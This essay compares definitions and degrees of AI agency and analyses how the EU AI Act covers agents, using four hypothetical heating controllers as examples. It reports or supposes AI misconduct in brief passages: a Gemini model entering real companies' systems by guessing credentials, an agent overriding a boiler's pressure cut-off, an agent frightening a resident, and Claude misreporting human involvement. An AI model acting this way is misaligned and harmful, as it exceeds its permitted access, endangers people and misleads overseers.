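Butlin doesn't require an agent to keep learning. A frozen copy of version (b)'s policy is still an agent on his account, because past learning explains why it heats the room. If an engineer trained a second network to imitate the frozen policy, using examples of the correct setting for each temperature, the two programs would control the heater identically, but only the first would be an agent. Butlin accepts this result because he thinks a system's history determines which standards of success apply to it. A tester could therefore tell the two programs apart only from their training records, not by experimenting on the heater.

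It is easier to test whether a system is still learning. Suppose a tester rewires the heater so that a setting of 0 gives full power and 2 turns it off. Version (a) would get the setting wrong every morning. Version (d) might notice that the room is getting colder and correct itself during the first morning. The next day, the tester starts one run with the notes version (d) saved and another with no notes or history. If version (d) chooses the right setting only when it has the notes, the system has learned but the model hasn't. If it also succeeds at once without them, and nothing else in the system has stored the answer, the model must have changed.

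### Judging what matters

A system could pursue its goal and learn from experience but still be unable to judge what matters in a situation. Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, calls this judgement appraisal and makes it one of five requirements for an agent. The others are standing intentions, perception, a choice among permitted actions, and feedback that can change the agent's later behaviour. A thermostat is not an agent in his theory because "nothing is appraised". Its threshold is fixed, and crossing it triggers the heater directly.

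Deciding for itself whether and when to act is a further ability. A system that acts only when told to can lack it and still be an agent, though not what Ferreira calls a complete one. In a system that has this ability, appraisal helps to set a threshold that depends on the circumstances. Each commitment $i$ has a readiness $\lambda_i$, which measures how strongly the situation calls for acting on it now. Without an instruction, the system considers acting on that commitment only if

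$$\lambda_i > \vartheta$$

The threshold $\vartheta$ rises when action would be risky or intrusive, or when the system is uncertain, and falls in an emergency. Passing it leads to a decision, which may be to wait. If a room is at 14 °C at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on. A system that appraised the situation might leave it off because the building was empty, but turn it on at once if a hard frost threatened the pipes. Ferreira uses psychological terms but does not claim that the system feels anything.

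Version (d) could have this further ability even though its harness starts it at four each morning, because a timer that only prompts the system to assess the situation leaves the decision to the system. A timer that turned the heater on directly would be only a trigger. The thermostat has a mandate but does not appraise its situation, so it is what Ferreira calls a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent.

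The theory has no experimental support, and its distinction between rules and appraisal may be hard to apply. An engineer could add the calendar, the fuel price and the frost forecast to version (a)'s formula, and its threshold would then depend on the circumstances too. Ferreira answers that a rule picks out a category someone defined in advance, whereas appraisal weighs the whole situation. One could test for appraisal by introducing a concern that no engineer had listed. If an email said that the room contained tulip bulbs that had to stay cool until Monday, version (d) might leave the heater off. The longer formula would heat the room as usual, because bulbs are not among its inputs.

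## Whether agency is a threshold or a matter of degree

Many researchers treat agency as a matter of degree, because each input an engineer adds to a thermostat's formula makes the thermostat slightly more like an agent, and there may be no single addition that turns it into one. Other researchers look for a feature that a system either has or lacks.

The choice between a threshold and a scale affects how rules are written. Suppose a city wants the operators of AI agents in public buildings to keep records of what the agents do. It could use a threshold to decide which operators must keep records and a scale to decide how much they must keep, perhaps a monthly summary for a system that only suggests heater settings and a complete log for one that runs the boilers unattended. Most rules of this kind need both, because if a duty starts at level 3 of a scale, the step from level 2 to level 3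 is a threshold.

### Four ways to measure degree

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. For example, someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to write the queries, choose the papers and take the notes. A system that can compile the review from the topic alone has more agency than the search engine. They chose the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that using it does not shift responsibility from people to machines.

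In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues prefer the word "agenticness" and see "no clear line" between agents and other AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system four scores from 0 to 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a single scale and name each level after the user's remaining role.

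| | What raises a system's degree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | freedom in how to reach a goal (underspecification); effects on the world with no person in between (directness of impact); behaviour that fits a measurable objective (goal-directedness); decisions that depend on one another over time (long-term planning) | a description |
| Shavit and colleagues | harder and more varied goals; more complex environments; adapting to the unexpected; succeeding with little supervision | a description |
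| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | less outside control (autonomy); more power over a more consequential environment (efficacy); more complex goals; a wider range of tasks (generality) | four scores from 0 to 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | a smaller role for the user | one level from 1 to 5 |

The lists overlap, but the same machine can rank differently on them. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, such a robot scores at least 3 for efficacy, which combines how much a system can change with where it acts. A system with limited power scores 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it works through people's decisions and 3 if it acts directly on physical things. Greater power adds one or two points. Shavit and colleagues give no extra points for acting physically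 and think many digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems, two of which contain language models that are now old:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

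Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or beats ChatGPT-3.5 in every column, so it is clearly more of an agent by this measure. The ranking of Claude and the car depends on how the dimensions are weighted. The car leads by 14 to 13 if the scores are simply added, but Claude leads by 19 to 18 if generality counts three times. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match oversight to each dimension separately instead of adding up the scores. Low autonomy might call only for periodic review, for example, while high autonomy might call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. A legislator who wants a single cut-off would have to choose the weights, because the scores don't determine them.

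Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales also contain thresholds. A system that pursues no goal, or that can only observe its environment, scores 0 on the corresponding scale, and they say it is not an agent.

### Scoring the language-model heater

The five roles in Feng and colleagues' scale show how much of the work remains with the user:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
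2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.
4. **Approver:** the user only signs off on consequential actions and removes obstacles, for example by supplying a password.
5. **Observer:** the user can read a log and press an emergency off switch.

Suppose that version (d) of the heating system, the one built around a language model, runs alone every night, and that the staff can only read its log or switch it off. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales it seems to score 4 for autonomy, since people can still step in if it misbehaves, 3 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Two changes to the system show where the schemes diverge:

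| Version (d) | Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Level (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs one heater alone | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| needs a caretaker's approval for each heater setting | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| runs a hospital's heating and ventilation alone | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The approval step lowers efficacy because the program can now affect the room only if a person approves. Moving the program to a hospital raises efficacy without changing the user's role. Feng and colleagues intend this result, since they define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and treat it as a choice separate from the agent's abilities and surroundings. In one of their examples, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

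Version (a), the fixed controller, would get the same three scores as version (d) in the top row. The two systems differ by one point on only one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, goal complexity. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat the thermostat and the language model alike.

The levels also do not measure risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that does so only after its user clicks "approve". A safety test that allowed no user help would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the two agents pose similar risks in practice.

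Even so, organisations have begun to attach duties to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. It traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can support regulation. But anyone who writes a level into a rule has to name the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues that calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and an "agent" only at level 5, when it is fully autonomous. Most systems people now call agents would not qualify. Eslami and Yu's five levels, described earlier, instead rank systems by what they can change about their own controllers.

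Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent will operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. If version (d) gained a tool that opens windows, its developer would have to renew the certificate. To find the level, a tester first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. Suppose the requirement is a warm room for 90% of meetings. Version (d) achieves this for 80% of meetings, either alone or with a caretaker who approves its settings, but for 95% when it can also ask which windows people tend to leave open. That puts it at level 3, but the same system would have been at level 5 if the tester had required only 75%. The test therefore partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

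### A loop with tools as the threshold

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call levels of autonomy a fallacy. They argue that a language model becomes agentic when someone puts it in a tool-use loop like the one in version (d). A chatbot that answers with a single pass through the model is structurally different, regardless of the amount of human supervision. On their account, a huge, state-of-the-art model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older one in a loop with permission to change a database is "highly agentic".

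With this threshold, an inspector can find the loop and the permissions in the code without judging how capable the model is, and the test stays the same as models improve. It also directs attention to the people who write the harness and decide what the model is allowed to access.

The case is harder if version (d)'s harness shows each tool call to a caretaker, who has to click "yes" before it runs. The system still has the loop and the tools, so it seems to pass the test. But Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call, and by that description this system has no autonomy. Feng and colleagues' levels raise a similar difficulty. The caretaker's only role is to approve, which suggests level 4, but Feng and colleagues also say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each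 action.

Two of the seven tool calls in the early-morning run described above changed the heater. The caretaker might have to approve all seven calls, only those two, or none. A caretaker might also approve everything without reading it, a problem that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. So the confirmation step brings back the differences of degree that the structural test was meant to remove.

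A system can also run in a loop without having permission to do much, or the reverse. A model that checks the weather forecast fifty times and then writes a report is in a loop, but it can influence only what its reader thinks. The workflow that asks a model once, at four in the morning, whether there is a meeting today has no loop around the model, yet a wrong answer could leave the heater off on a freezing night. Raising version (d)'s limit from one turn to two would turn a single inference into a loop, but that change seems unlikely to matter more than whether the system can control a boiler.

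Osmond and Jego's case is therefore strongest as an argument about where agency begins in language-model systems. It doesn't show that all systems above that threshold are equally agentic, and their own wording suggests otherwise. They call some systems "highly agentic", and their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. Their test also gives no reason to exclude version (a), which acts on a heater in a loop with nobody confirming its settings. To exclude it, they would have to require a language model in the loop, even though the model's size is irrelevant.

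Benthall and Clark set a threshold based on use. They accept that Shavit and colleagues' components are matters of degree, but reserve "agentic AI" for AI services that carry out several connected steps within a business. A robot that explored the deep sea by itself would not count, however well it adapted. This definition matches how companies sell such products, but it would be a strange limit for a safety rule.

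### Minimum requirements, then a scale

Bent combines the two approaches. To be an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- **Environmental impact:** its actions change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it pursues objectives through "multi-step planning and execution, not just optimization", and can adapt its goals to circumstances.
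- **State awareness:** it keeps and updates some representation of its environment, which lasts from one interaction to the next and affects its decisions.

All four heaters have a measurable effect on the room, so the other two requirements decide which of them pass:

| Heater | Goal-directed behaviour | State awareness | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) fixed controller | no, since it plans nothing and its target is fixed | only with integral action | no |
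| (b) reinforcement learner | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful |
| (c) BDI program | yes | yes, in its beliefs | yes |
| (d) language-model agent | yes | yes within a run, but between runs only if it saves notes | yes |

With integral action, version (a) does better on state awareness than one might expect, because the integral term serves as an estimate of the heat loss once the room temperature has settled. The controller still fails because it does not plan.

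Version (b) is harder to classify. It can learn to accept short-term losses, which looks like pursuing a goal, but Q-learning never plans a sequence of steps. Its estimates persist from day to day, but they record the value of actions rather than the state of the room. A strict reading of Bent's requirements would exclude it. A frozen copy of its policy, which reacts only to the current temperature, would fail those requirements on any reading.

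Bent excludes purely reactive systems mostly by stipulation. Bent says the requirements come from recurring themes in Russell and Norvig, Shavit and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. But Russell and Norvig's best-known definition includes reactive systems, and the other two groups decline to set a minimum. Chan and colleagues do mention long-term planning, but as something that adds to agency. Bent makes a good argument that researchers need a shared minimum, but it would equally support a higher threshold or a lower one, such as the weak notion of agency.

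A stipulated definition can still be useful if it draws the line in a helpful place. This one excludes the ordinary thermostat, and few people would object to that. It may also exclude many simple reinforcement learners, which is a drawback for a proposal meant to preserve the term's varied history.

Systems that pass are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. Bent rates a standard robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate for autonomy, because it can work for long periods and return to its charger when the battery is low, and for coherence, because it stores maps. It reaches only the threshold level for interaction and goals. It is weakest on learning, because it can't improve with experience.

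Elsewhere, Bent excludes static expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists) partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of the minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. That leaves Bent's other reason, that these programs do not act on their environment. This reason would no longer apply if an engineer connected one to a heater.

### How much autonomy people give agents

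Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also combines a threshold with a scale. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and then measures how independently agents work. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

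The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause, along with users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step but kept watching.

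The same product can therefore be autonomous in one session and not in the next under Osmond and Jego's confirmation test. Anthropic likewise treats autonomy as a characteristic of each deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product's design. A certificate could still cap a product's level of autonomy, but it could not show how much autonomy users actually give the product.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

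These figures are rough. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work fairly easily. The data come from a single company and end in early 2026. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code builds on these measures, extends to April 2026 and covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

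Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in, and should not require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the behaviour of experienced users gives it some support.

In the same study, Claude rated the autonomy and risk of the tool calls from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule that based duties on autonomy alone would place stricter duties on the program that sends reminders than on the one that moves chemicals.

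## How the EU AI Act covers agents without defining them

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, regulates "AI systems" and does not define "agent". Most of its duties depend on what a system is for, and none are tied to a level of autonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this a deliberate choice, because lawmakers do not have to rewrite a functional definition whenever engineers adopt a new design.

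### The definition, element by element

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The four heating systems compare as follows:

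| | (a) fixed controller | (b) reinforcement learner | (c) BDI program | (d) language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some autonomy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | no | yes, until someone freezes it | its beliefs change, but its plans don't | its notes change, but its model doesn't |
| Objectives | the target temperature | the reward | the stored desires | the user's instruction |
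| Inference | no | yes | unclear | yes |
| Influence on an environment | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains these elements in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Autonomy requires only some independence from human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in every input is still autonomous enough if it works out the output by itself, so an ordinary chatbot and version (a) both qualify.

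Explicit objectives include the cost functions of control theory and the cumulative rewards of reinforcement learning. Implicit objectives are those an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether a language model really has goals. It also doesn't have to decide whether saved notes count as learning, because adaptiveness is optional.

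The Act's definition of an AI system does not require a feedback loop. A program that labels photographs and receives no information about what happens next is an AI system under the Act, although few engineers in the four traditions would call it an agent.

### Why the thermostat is outside and the BDI program may not be

The inference requirement excludes ordinary software. Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, rules out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission interprets "infers how to" as referring largely to how people build a system. They can use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods, the latter of which draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded.

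Version (a) uses neither, since an engineer chose its formula and its gain. The guidelines don't discuss thermostats, but they exclude programs that follow fixed human-written rules without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Version (a) would probably still be excluded if a learning algorithm chose the gain, because the Commission also excludes machine learning that only estimates parameters for an established physics model. It also excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

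The emphasis on how people build a system means, oddly, that two heaters with identical behaviour can fall into different categories. If an engineer freezes the policy that version (b) learned in the two-state room, that policy is still the product of reinforcement learning, which the Commission lists as an AI technique. The same rule written by hand would be ordinary software. Butlin's account of agency also depends on a system's history. A learner this small might still be excluded on other grounds, because a basic statistical rule could match its performance, but one that managed a large building probably would not be.

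Version (c) is harder to classify. People wrote all of its plans, which suggests that it is outside the definition. But it selects plans by matching them against its stored beliefs, and the Commission includes "matching" and "chaining" among the operations by which a knowledge-based system reasons. A program whose only plan is to turn on the heater when there is a meeting at nine and the room is cold is probably outside the definition, because that plan is hardly more than an if-then rule. A program that derives new beliefs from old ones and resolves conflicts among dozens of plans is probably inside it.

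The guidelines do not specify where the line between these two falls, and their examples conflict. They include "search and optimisation methods" but exclude a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a formula. They treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means. The developer of version (c) could first check whether that version's use carries any duties under the Act, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have none.

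### The Commission's answer on agents

The Commission says on its AI Act help site that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, undated). An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It usually also has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions of these two things are sufficient to cover agents, but describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage".

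The answer also reports broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. Version (a) fits that description, but the Act does not apply to it. The existing definitions therefore cover agents built on language models, but not everything that engineers call an agent.

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. In version (d), the company that trained the model has duties for the model. The company that built the heating system around it is the provider of an AI system, and has whatever duties come with that system's use. A building owner who uses the finished product is its deployer.

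### Duties and dates

| Duty | What it depends on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| no harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | the system's effect on people | February 2025 |
| transparency | whether the system interacts with people or generates content | 2 August 2026 |
| high-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III | the intended use | 2 December 2027 |
| high-risk requirements for products regulated under the laws in Annex I | the product and its safety | 2 August 2028 |
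| duties on providers of general-purpose models | the model | enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The ban on manipulation already applies to every agent that is an AI system. If a developer trains a home heating agent to cut bills, and the agent learns to frighten a frail resident into leaving the heating off in January, that could well breach the ban. The European Commission notes that developers may need to build in safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

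The transparency rules require providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, though for systems on the market before August 2026 this duty began only on 2 December. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) quotes the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who named chatbots and AI agents together as systems that interact with people. The duty to inform people applies to version (d) if residents can write to it, since they must be able to tell that it is not a caretaker, but not if it only reads a calendar and sets the heater.

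Agent-like features matter most directly in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Such a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The provider of a model with systemic risk must manage its risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, even if another company builds the heating system.

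WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained over model providers in August 2026. The office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### From a living room to a district heating network

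A high-risk system must meet requirements including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Whether version (d) is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, discusses heating in some detail. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

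In a home, version (d) would be high-risk only if it were a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product had to be assessed by an outside body. A safety component is a part that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission says a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. A system that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently may be one if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

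The draft counts damage to property as harm, so a comfort system that could let pipes freeze and burst might be a safety component. Even then, an ordinary wireless thermostat would probably not be high-risk, because the EU law on radio equipment lets manufacturers assess the safety of such products themselves.

A district heating network, which pipes heat from a central plant to many buildings, comes under Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of heating. In the draft, the European Commission interprets this narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be one that a member state has formally identified as critical. The results for version (d) would be:

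| What version (d) does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| sets the heating schedule in a home | no | failure causes discomfort or higher bills |
| controls combustion in a home gas boiler | yes, if the boiler needs outside assessment | failure could release carbon monoxide |
| schedules a district network's boilers to save fuel | not under Annex III | it optimises and has no protective function |
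| shuts down the boilers of a critical operator when pressure is dangerous | yes | it directly protects the network |
| does the same for an operator not identified as critical | not under Annex III | the operator lacks the required status |

The last system might still be high-risk as a safety component of pressure equipment, under the rules that apply from August 2028.

The systems in all five rows could share the same model, harness and loop. If the provider replaced the language model in the fourth row with a large reinforcement learner, the system would still be high-risk. The taxonomy in Nannini and colleagues also sorts office software by use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that drafts sales emails mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, even though most such agents share the same tool-calling design.

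The technical design still matters in two ways. If version (a) did the job in the fourth row, the Act would not apply, because version (a) is not an AI system. An independent pressure valve might also affect the classification, because for critical infrastructure the European Commission says assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm if the system fails.

Adding a person does not take a system out of a listed use. If an engineer had to approve each shutdown, version (d) would have the same purpose and would still be high-risk, though it would drop from level 5 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't change the classification either, because the draft treats linked components, including "agentic AI systems", as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

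The narrow interpretation of Annex III excludes some systems whose errors could cause widespread harm. Version (d) could schedule the boilers so badly during a frost that thousands of homes went cold, but the draft would not count it as a safety component of the network because its purpose is to save fuel. The draft gives a similar example from the electricity supply, a forecasting system that is not high-risk even though its errors could affect the stability of the grid. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the category's stated aim of addressing failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale.

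### When behaviour drifts

A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, but an agent may behave differently a few months later. The Act deals with this through the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this roughly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose version (d) monitors pressure in a district network and saves notes for itself. In October it records that one sensor often gives false alarms. By January it ignores that sensor even when the pressure is really rising. Nobody has changed the code or the model, so it is unclear whether this is adaptation the provider anticipated or a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

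Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. In this case, without a record of the notes and the decisions that followed from them, the provider can't show that the system running in January is still the one it assessed.

The conclusion applies only to "untraceable" changes, and a system can change a great deal and still be traceable. Version (b) may revise its estimates every day, but it has only four of them in the two-state room, and a provider could log them all. For version (d), logs would show when the note about the sensor appeared, but not necessarily why the model gave that note so much weight. Drift could also occur if the model's supplier updated the model without telling the company that built the heating system.

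Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the pressure monitor, that would include every valve it can close and every building that would then lose heat. The inventory shows how much harm drift could do, though it doesn't prevent drift.

### Whether a fixed purpose fits an agent that chooses its own steps

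Osmond and Jego think the Act has a more basic flaw. They argue that a static intended purpose does not suit a system that generates its own path to a goal, because its developer cannot foresee any of the intermediate actions.

That objection overstates the problem for an agent with few tools. The developer of the home version of (d) can't predict the order of its tool calls but knows that the heater setting will be between 0 and 2. It is stronger for an agent that can browse the web or run any code it writes. Even then, an intended purpose describes a use, not the steps towards it, so a provider can specify "keep this network's pressure safe" without listing every action in advance.

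The draft guidelines also make intended purpose less static than Osmond and Jego suggest. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. A company that sold version (d) as an agent for "any heating system" could therefore have sold a high-risk system. This closes a loophole, but it leaves providers with much of the uncertainty about general-purpose agents.

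Osmond and Jego also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down. In their example, a deployer takes a freely available language model, puts it in a tool-use loop and connects it to a live database. They say the Act gives no clear way to assign responsibility for what the combined system does.

The Act deals with this example better than they allow. The supplier of the model is responsible for the model, and whoever builds the loop and puts the result into service is the provider of a new AI system. As the European Commission summarises Article 25 in the draft, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A network operator that bought version (d) to schedule boilers and then put it in charge of emergency shutdowns would meet the third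 condition.

The rule is less helpful when no person makes the change. Suppose the operator only tells version (d) to cut fuel costs, and the agent discovers it can keep the boilers running by overriding their pressure cut-off. It is then interfering with a safety function, although nobody has given it a new purpose. One could blame the operator for giving it access to the cut-off, or the provider for failing to foresee this and block it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could set out how to divide responsibility in such cases.

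### Agents that act before anyone sells them

Much of the Act is product law, so many of its duties begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports on several agents that caused trouble before that point. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

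A Commission spokesperson said that month that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are still in testing. The Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled, but those remedies are of little use against a model that is not yet on sale.

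The Commission's answer also concerns models, not the systems built from them. If a small company built version (d) on another firm's model, and the unreleased agent shut down a real heating network by mistake during a test, the model's supplier might have duties under the Act. It is much less clear that the high-risk requirements would apply yet to the company that built the agent.

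## Official definitions outside the AI Act and who answers for an agent's acts

Most official definitions of AI agents appear in documents that impose no duties. Osmond and Jego, who surveyed eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, found in March 2026 that no binding legal definition of agentic AI was in wide use. American contract law, by contrast, has defined an "electronic agent" since 1999, and a one-line program can meet that definition.

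### What public bodies have written

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote the definition of an AI system that the AI Act closely follows. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, collects the features that earlier definitions mention most often and matches them to that definition. A companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and pursue it for long periods with little supervision.

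The OECD's underlying definition requires inference, so it excludes version (a) of the heating system, the fixed controller, for the same reason the AI Act does. Without that requirement, the description of AI agents would almost cover the controller, which responds to changing readings and needs no tools. The description of agentic AI combines features that need not occur together. A single model that ran a hospital's heating for a year without supervision would have most of them, but it would not be a group of agents. According to its disclaimer, the article gives the authors' own opinions, not necessarily the OECD's.

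The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. According to Osmond and Jego, it reserves "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents, uses outside tools and keeps a lasting memory that it learns from. They object that one system with tools is already agentic. A rule based on the EDPS's wording would not cover version (d), the language-model system, even if it could shut down a hospital's boilers by itself. The definition comes from a series of foresight reports that aim to anticipate technology trends, according to the EDPS's *TechSonar* page.

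Osmond and Jego also list a "learning-and-memory myth" among the recurring errors in official definitions. But their own proposed definition describes a system that adapts its behaviour in response to human feedback, which sounds much like learning.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most concrete description. Its January 2026 notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" (the harness) that gives the model tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". Of the four heaters, only version (d) fits this description, because the others contain no generative model. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms.

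NIST limited its request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The request would therefore not cover a copy of version (d) that could only read the calendar and the forecast, until the heater tool was added. NIST asked for advice on security, and the notice created no duties.

Osmond and Jego criticise NIST's 2023 risk management framework, which treats autonomy as a sliding scale. They also think its testing procedures suit systems with a fixed output better than systems that generate a new series of steps each time. The January notice addresses part of this criticism, since it mentions the harness and includes questions about permissions, human approval and ways to undo an agent's actions.

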